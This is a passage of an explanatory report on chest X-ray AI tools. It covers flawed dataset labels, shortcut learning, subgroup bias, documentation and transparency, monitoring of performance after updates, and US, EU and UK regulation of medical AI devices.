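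The collection's documentation gave false reassurance. It listed an expected label accuracy above 90%, but the developers had measured accuracy on a different collection. A radiologist might have spotted the two meanings of "emphysema" in a list of the search terms, but looking at 50 films was enough to reveal the problem. A hospital can also test whether a model uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax without seeing any training data. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) reports such a test of CheXNet, a model developed on the NIH films. The test used 6,248 X-rays on which radiologists had marked both pneumothoraces and chest drains.

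Oakden-Rayner thinks the reports are a large part of the problem. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", and even better software can't extract a finding that the report omits. Rafferty and colleagues found more fault with the software. In their study, two radiologists checked 120 films from each of two other collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the 120 CheXpert films, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of those.

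That agreement rate probably underestimates agreement across whole collections. The sample had equal numbers of each label, and the researchers had renamed "lung lesion" as "lung cancer", a label that a radiologist could reasonably reject. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films.

The benchmark that Bui and colleagues audited better shows the value of records. Its labels were derived from diagnosis codes by an undocumented rule, which the researchers worked out by comparing the labels with the hospital's original codes. "Lung cancer" meant a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, so only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a cancer that began in the lung or its airways. The code that most often produced a "fracture" label was for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. A radiologist looking at the films might have noticed that many labels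 were wrong, but would have had trouble working out why.

### Sick and healthy films from different sources

Rafferty and colleagues trained a network to tell four public collections of films apart, and its average sensitivity was 98.5%. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 films of a disease from one collection and 1,000 films without it from another. A model that told these two sources apart equally well would diagnose about 98.5% of new films from them correctly, even if it had learned nothing about the disease. At a hospital whose films all look like those from one source, it would give nearly every patient the same diagnosis.

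The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues examined had learned shortcuts. A systematic review by Roberts and colleagues (2021) found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) cite that review in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* and give shortcut learning as one major reason for the lack.

Pooling collections can also duplicate films if one collection already contains films from another. The same film can then appear in both training and test data under different names, or in a supposedly external collection. A table of every film's source, broken down by diagnosis, would expose the confounding between source and diagnosis, and a list of each collection's own sources would expose the overlap. Without those records, a good test is to use sick and healthy patients from one new hospital, because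 the source then doesn't indicate the diagnosis.

### Patients whom the average hides

Chest X-ray models trained on large public collections can also miss disease more often in under-served groups, according to evidence cited in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied this problem in 2021. An overall score can hide it if the affected group is small.

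A table of who is in the training data can be a misleading guide to such problems. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, 62.6% of the films that Rafferty and colleagues used came from patients over 65 and about 31% from those aged 40 to 64, but the model's AUC was 0.824 for the older group and 0.966 for the younger one. These figures don't fit the paper's own conclusion that performance closely follows representation.

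Testing each group separately is more reliable, provided the test distinguishes false positives from missed disease. On the CheXpert films, the model's AUC was lower for women than for men (0.798 against 0.853), and the women's disadvantage was mainly false positives. Its average sensitivity was slightly higher for women (78% against 75%), but its specificity was much lower (57% against 80%). The AUCs alone might have suggested that the model missed more disease in women. The model's sensitivity and specificity were both lower for patients under 40 than for those aged 40 to 64.

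Even this test needs records of the test patients. Rafferty and colleagues had no age or sex data for MIMIC-CXR, so they couldn't compare groups there. The test's labels can also contain the bias it is meant to find. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in one group, they will have recorded some of those sick patients as healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating care that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had spent too little on them. A record of what the label measured would have revealed the problem, which could not have been found by checking the predictions against spending.

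### Software that checks the films

Some faults are visible in the images, so software can check for them before training begins. Selby and colleagues built a free pipeline called AutoQC, using films from 39 centres in seven countries. It standardises brightness and contrast, paints over text and markers, crops films and corrects their rotation. It also sets aside poor-quality or unsuitable films for someone to review.

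AutoQC removed all the text and markers from 88.5% of films, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5% of films, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. It caught only 34% of films with poor image quality, mostly because it missed scratches and lost pixels. It caught all the poor films without those defects.

The team also trained networks to recognise the projection of frontal films, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. A network trained on the original films became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had partly been relying on the text. Networks trained on cleaned films worked on films with or without text. This is good evidence that cleaning removes one shortcut, but the experiment didn't test whether cleaning improves diagnosis.

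AutoQC can also correct some records. The files' descriptions gave the projection for only 56.5% of films, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have mislabelled a side view as frontal. But the pipeline doesn't check diagnoses, so it wouldn't detect that a film labelled "emphysema" shows air under the skin. Painting over text also can't remove the clues to a film's origin that Zech and colleagues found in the rest of the image.

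### What a buyer can see

Hospitals rarely have access to a manufacturer's films, so they depend on what the manufacturer discloses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorises. Three studies have counted what these summaries contain: *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. About three quarters of the devices in each study were for radiology.

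| Devices | Information disclosed | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| 903 listed by August 2024 | A clinical performance study | 55.9% |
| | Study data by sex | 16.1% |
| | Study data by age | 13.0% |
| 168 authorised in 2024 | Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% |
| | Patients' sex | 43.5% |
| | Patients' race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| 691 cleared by 2023 | Locations of study sites | 18.4% |

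These counts mainly concern the patients used to test a device, and none shows how many manufacturers disclose where the training data came from. They also leave out the newest devices. The number of cleared AI medical devices had reached 1,357 by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

For *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) searched public documents on 14 radiology products in Europe, all in a medium-to-high risk class. The documents included at least some information about where the training data came from for five products, and about how people had labelled it for three. The median product scored 29.1% for transparency on a list of 55 questions. The search was done in January 2023 and allowed at most ten minutes per manufacturer's website, so it may have missed some documents, but a busy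 hospital might not search for longer.

European law does little to make this information public. Only makers of implantable devices and devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary of safety and performance, according to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a study from May 2026, describes the EU's public device register as still unfilled and lacking details of validation. Hospitals may be able to get more information. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations using them about the systems' performance and known limitations. In *Guiding AI in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology suggests doing this with model cards that include the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data.

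### The STANDING Together recommendations

Alderman and colleagues set out what such documents should contain. Their 29 recommendations, called STANDING Together, drew on input from more than 350 people from 58 countries, including patients, clinicians, computer scientists and regulators. Participants voted on draft items over several rounds, and the team revised the wording in between.

Eighteen of the recommendations tell the people who build a dataset what to document. Several would help to expose the faults described above:

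- **Patients:** how many people the data represent, and how to tell them apart if some have several records.
- **Origins:** where the data came from, how the builders selected them, and which earlier datasets they reused.
- **Groups:** who is in the data, who is missing and why, and whether patients described their own ethnicity and other attributes or someone else did.
- **Changes:** any edits to the data, and any shifts over time in patients, equipment or medical practice.
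- **Limitations:** missing data and known or suspected biases, including those of measuring devices. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

The other 11 recommendations are meant to help people who use a dataset to develop or evaluate a tool find and reduce biases. Alderman and colleagues don't want the list used as a checklist. They regard missing information as a limitation in itself, so "ethnicity unknown" is a useful entry. The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them. They also can't guarantee that a developer used the data properly. Even a dataset that records every patient number correctly leaks information between the training and test sets if a developer splits it by film instead of by patient.

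### Complete records and local failure

A manufacturer could follow every recommendation and still sell a tool that fails at a particular hospital. Rafferty and colleagues trained several networks on the same Stanford films, so all of them would have the same training-data records. On the Spanish films, one of these networks reached an AUC of 0.880 and another only 0.543, barely better than guessing. A Spanish hospital could not have chosen between them using any description of the Stanford films.

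A single external test wouldn't have been enough either, because the network that did so well in Spain scored just 0.631 in Boston. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites the argument that developers and hospitals should repeat validation wherever they deploy a model. A local test is better evidence than any document that a tool works on a hospital's own patients.

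Training records are still needed to interpret an accuracy test. Bui and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a public network that turns X-rays into numerical summaries. Its published training list showed that it had been trained on 96.6% of their X-rays, though without the diagnoses. Anyone without the list could have mistaken a test on those X-rays for an independent one.

Training-data records can also explain a failure. A local test might show that a tool misses pneumothorax in new arrivals, but not why. If the records show that 80% of the pneumothorax cases used in training had chest drains, that would suggest the tool learned to detect the drains, which new arrivals don't yet have. The hospital would then also know to avoid replacing it with another tool trained on the same films.

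## Do change records and monitoring keep a tool valid after updates?

A local test shows that one version of a tool worked on one hospital's patients and scanners during the weeks of the test. The result can go out of date if the manufacturer retrains the model or changes its threshold. It can also go out of date if the hospital buys another scanner, installs new image-processing software on an old one, or receives older patients through a new contract with nursing homes. Clinicians may also start using the tool differently, for example to choose which films to read first when they used to consult it only after reading.

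A change record describes a deliberate change. Monitoring can reveal the effects of changes that nobody reported, or effects that nobody foresaw. A hospital needs both, because the manufacturer knows when it has updated the model but usually doesn't know when the hospital's patients change, for example when more of them come from nursing homes.

### An update that improves the average

In an invented example, a manufacturer runs the old and new versions of its tool on the same 1,000 films, all of which show a pneumothorax. One hundred of the films come from a single scanner model.

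| Films | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from one scanner model | 90 (90%) | 74 (74%) |
| 900 from all other scanners | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

After an update, the manufacturer can truthfully announce that overall sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92%. But a hospital that uses only a scanner model on which the tool got worse would go from missing 10 pneumothoraces in 100 to missing 26.

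Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 films, a result of 74% suggests a true sensitivity somewhere between about 65% and 82%. If the test had included only 10 films from that scanner, a drop from 9 to 7 would have meant very little, so the record has to give the number of films as well as the percentage. To reveal the fault and help someone trace it, a change record would need:

- the hash and threshold of each version, and a list of the test films, so that others can repeat the comparison
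- both versions' results for each scanner model and each important group of patients
- both versions' results on films without the finding, since a new version can raise its sensitivity just by flagging more films
- the individual films on which the two versions disagreed, with both scores
- the reason for the update, any known weaknesses, and the person who approved it

The scores help show which repairs are possible. If the new version still ranks the films from the affected scanner well but scores them all too low, a separate threshold for that scanner may be enough. If it ranks them badly, no threshold will fix the problem, and the manufacturer has to change the model or the image processing.

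### Watching a tool in use

The easiest form of monitoring checks only the tool's inputs. Software can count the films from each scanner, measure their brightness and track the patients' ages, then raise an alarm when these figures drift from those in the original test. This gives early warning, but many such changes are harmless, and an alarm doesn't show which ones matter.

Monitoring a tool's output also takes little effort. In the London mammography trial by Kelly and colleagues, for example, Google's AI marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service, far more than the human readers did, before the team corrected the AI's threshold.

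The team could have detected a shift of that size quickly, without knowing which women had cancer. Suppose they had expected the tool to mark 6% of women. That would be 30 of the first 500, and chance would rarely have moved the total by more than about 10. At 11.3%, the tool would have marked 56 or 57.

The faulty pneumothorax update would be much harder to spot this way. Suppose a busy chest unit takes 1,000 films a month on the affected scanner, 100 of them show a pneumothorax, and the tool's specificity is 90% before and after the update. The old version flags 90 true cases and 90 false ones, 180 in all. The new version flags 74 true cases and the same 90 false ones, 164 in all. Chance can move the monthly total by about 24 in either direction, so a drop of 16 would not stand out, even though it means the tool has missed 16 more patients with a pneumothorax.

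To detect a fault like this, the unit has to compare the tool's output with confirmed diagnoses. It could take 100 patients whose pneumothorax a CT scan or later treatment confirmed, and count how many the tool had flagged. A result near 74 instead of 90 would be a clear warning. But this method leaves out patients whose pneumothorax nobody found, and there will be more of them if clinicians rely on the tool.

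Re-reading a random sample of unflagged films would help to find those patients, but it takes a lot of work. In the example, the old version misses 10 cases among 820 unflagged films (1.2%), and the new one misses 26 among 836 (3.1%). A sample of 100 would contain about one missed case with the old version and three with the new. That difference is too small to rely on, so the unit would need to re-read several hundred films.

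### Silent running and rollback

A hospital can avoid much of this work by running a new version silently before switching to it. Both versions process every film, but clinicians see only the old version's output. When the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so a radiologist needs to review only the films on which they disagree to tell which is better. If they disagree on 60 of the month's 1,000 films and each takes five minutes to settle, the review takes five hours. She might find 18 pneumothoraces that only the old version flagged and 2 that only the new one flagged, which accounts for the net loss of 16.

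Running the new version silently alongside the old one doesn't reveal errors that both make. It also can't show how clinicians will respond to the new output, since they haven't seen it.

If a fault appears only after the switch, the hospital may want to return to the previous version. It can do this quickly only if the manufacturer has kept that version and its settings available and someone has decided in advance what result would trigger the change. Going back doesn't correct reports clinicians have already signed, so the hospital would need its log to identify the patients whose films the faulty version processed. It could then run the old version on those films and have a radiologist review any on which the two versions disagree.

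Returning to the old version helps only when the update caused the problem. If the hospital has replaced its scanners, the old version may do just as badly on the new images.

### American plans for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan is an exception that Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can later make the changes it lists without a new application.

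The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed, tested and released, and their likely effects. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had acted. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three of its main routes to market.

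An earlier version of the guidance gives the example of a tool that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious films up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the manufacturer raise sensitivity by retraining the model and add compatible X-ray machines. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests and does equally well on the new machines, the manufacturer can release it. But if the manufacturer trains a model on the same films to detect pneumothorax, it has to apply again, even if that model is just as accurate, because the plan didn't mention pneumothorax.

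The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, to guard against a gradual decline. Suppose a tool starts with 90% sensitivity, its plan accepts any update that loses no more than 2 percentage points, and four updates in a row lose 1.5 points each. Every update passes when compared with its predecessor, but sensitivity falls to 84%. A comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, which lowered sensitivity to 87%.

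Several of the guidance's questions for manufacturers are relevant to the faulty update. They cover which high-risk subgroups, such as particular imaging protocols, need separate evaluation, how users will see the version number beside a result, whether users can decline an update, and whether there is a plan for rolling back. Another is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell those patients if the result changes in a way that matters, which could be important for a patient whose missed pneumothorax the new version would have caught. If an update fails its tests because of a fault in the update itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

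These are recommendations, so a plan may still leave gaps. A plan that required at least 90% sensitivity for each scanner model would have blocked the update in the example, but one that set only an overall target would have allowed it. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the testing methods and performance requirements, which would help hospitals tell such plans apart. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, the manufacturer must follow it, and a deviation would generally make the device illegal to sell.

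A plan controls what the manufacturer does. It can require the manufacturer to monitor the tool in use, but the hospital may still change its scanners or start seeing different patients.

FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued that January, recommends what manufacturers should document throughout a device's life, but is marked "not for implementation". DLA Piper (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality and change management among the draft's main concerns, and McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* notes that the draft encourages manufacturers to give users model cards. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI top priorities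 for the following 12 months.

### When another company updates the model

Generative AI produces new text or images, such as a draft report on an X-ray. Many companies build such tools on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The foundation model could therefore change even if the toolmaker changes nothing.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its 26 questions and main ideas. The FDA paper sorts a device's functions by how independently they act, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It also considers judging devices partly as the medical profession judges doctors, through tests of knowledge followed by supervised practice and periodic re-examination. Evidence from practice could come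 from past patients' data, from running the device without using its outputs in care, or from clinicians' review of the outputs. After approval, a manufacturer might repeat the tests regularly and have clinicians check samples of the outputs.

Under current rules, a design change triggers new checks. Lenz points out that a generative tool's performance might drift without any distinct design change, so nothing would trigger them. According to Covington, the FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, and asks whether contracts or technical controls could help the manufacturer detect changes to a third-party model. The simplest technical control would be to fix the version of the foundation model, run any new version silently, and switch to it only after it passes testing.

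None of this is policy yet. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance documents years later.

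### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which covers most software that helps diagnose disease from X-rays. For these tools, the Act sets out duties on both manufacturers and hospitals:

- **Data:** training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and manufacturers must examine them for bias and document their origin (Article 10).
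- **Logs:** the system must record events automatically (Article 12), and manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).
- **Transparency:** the instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and any changes the manufacturer has planned in advance (Article 13).
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias (Article 14).

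The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is short. In the invented lawsuit over a missed pneumothorax, the patient sued a year after his visit. A hospital that had kept its logs for only six months could not have shown that the tool displayed no flag that night. The Act also doesn't explicitly require a diagnostic tool's log to include the threshold or what appeared on the screen.

Under the Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the first assessment covered (Article 43), an arrangement similar to the American plan.

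These duties did not yet bind makers of diagnostic tools in December 2026. Under the Act's 2024 text, they would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply only through the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. That regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices in use, and to obtain approval for significant changes.

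British requirements come mainly from medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to gather evidence from devices in use and report serious incidents, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The MHRA has also published advisory principles with the American and Canadian regulators, on change control plans in 2023 and on transparency in 2024. At a conference in Boston, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

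All three regimes put more weight on records and testing than on what a clinician sees for each patient.

| | Explaining a result | Showing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The change-plan guidance doesn't ask for explanations of individual results | It asks about uncertainty in test results and reference diagnoses, not about each patient |
| EU AI Act | Instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, "where applicable" | Instructions must state accuracy, but the Act requires no confidence display for each patient |
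| United Kingdom | Advisory principles encourage manufacturers to share how a device reached its result, when this is available | Device law sets no specific duty to show uncertainty for each patient |

American law exempts some software from device regulation if it lets a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray tool remains a regulated device however good its explanations are. The EU AI Act includes a right to an explanation (Article 86), but it applies to a separate list of uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Being a medical device is not enough to bring a diagnostic tool under Article 86.

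The regulators' restraint is reasonable given the experiments with clinicians. A law requiring a heatmap with every flag would have made manufacturers supply a feature that hasn't clearly helped clinicians catch errors. Requiring manufacturers to test their displays with clinicians, including on cases where the tool is wrong, would be easier to justify.

### Who should do the checking?

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the evaluation and pay for it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want manufacturers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they argue that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

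In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address infrastructure and resource barriers, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) describes manufacturers that were surprised by the FDA's lengthy requests for more information, because the agency had said little about what an application for an AI device should contain. By that account, clearer documentation rules could reduce manufacturers' work as well as add to it.

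The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that requirements should rise with risk, but fears that a grid of categories would create sudden jumps. Companies might then design products to stay just inside a lighter category instead of making them safer. The Chamber also wants devices tested on the specific tasks they perform, not on general "competency", and asks the FDA for examples of when silent running would provide enough evidence. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers have a different concern about the competency approach, questioning the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

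The Chamber is right about specific tests, since a tool could pass a broad examination in radiology and still miss a quarter of pneumothoraces on one type of scanner. But specific tests don't remove the need for monitoring. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA wants monitoring because tests on past data provide a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The outdated threshold in London supports the FDA's reasoning.

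The two examples also suggest how manufacturers and hospitals could divide the testing. Only the manufacturer could have caught the faulty pneumothorax update before release, because it had both versions and films from many scanners to test them on. Having every hospital repeat that test would be wasteful. In London, the fault appeared only when the tool processed current local images. A manufacturer can't find such faults alone, because the hospital holds the images and the later diagnoses. Making manufacturers legally responsible for performance would give them a reason to pay for local checks, but hospitals would still have to supply the data.

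The Paragon Health Institute proposes a cheaper system in which manufacturers would periodically retest their devices on existing test data, and registries would combine performance data from many health systems. Retesting would catch a change in the model, including one another company made without notice. It wouldn't catch a change in scanners or patients, because the test data would stay the same. Registries could catch those changes, but only if they broke down their results by scanner and hospital. Otherwise, the combined results could hide a local failure, as the 92% average did.

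The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. That caution seems justified when monitoring means little more than counting flags, which could have left the pneumothorax fault unnoticed for months. The exchange would be safer if monitoring included confirmed diagnoses, but that kind of monitoring takes the most work, and hospitals already say they lack the resources for oversight.
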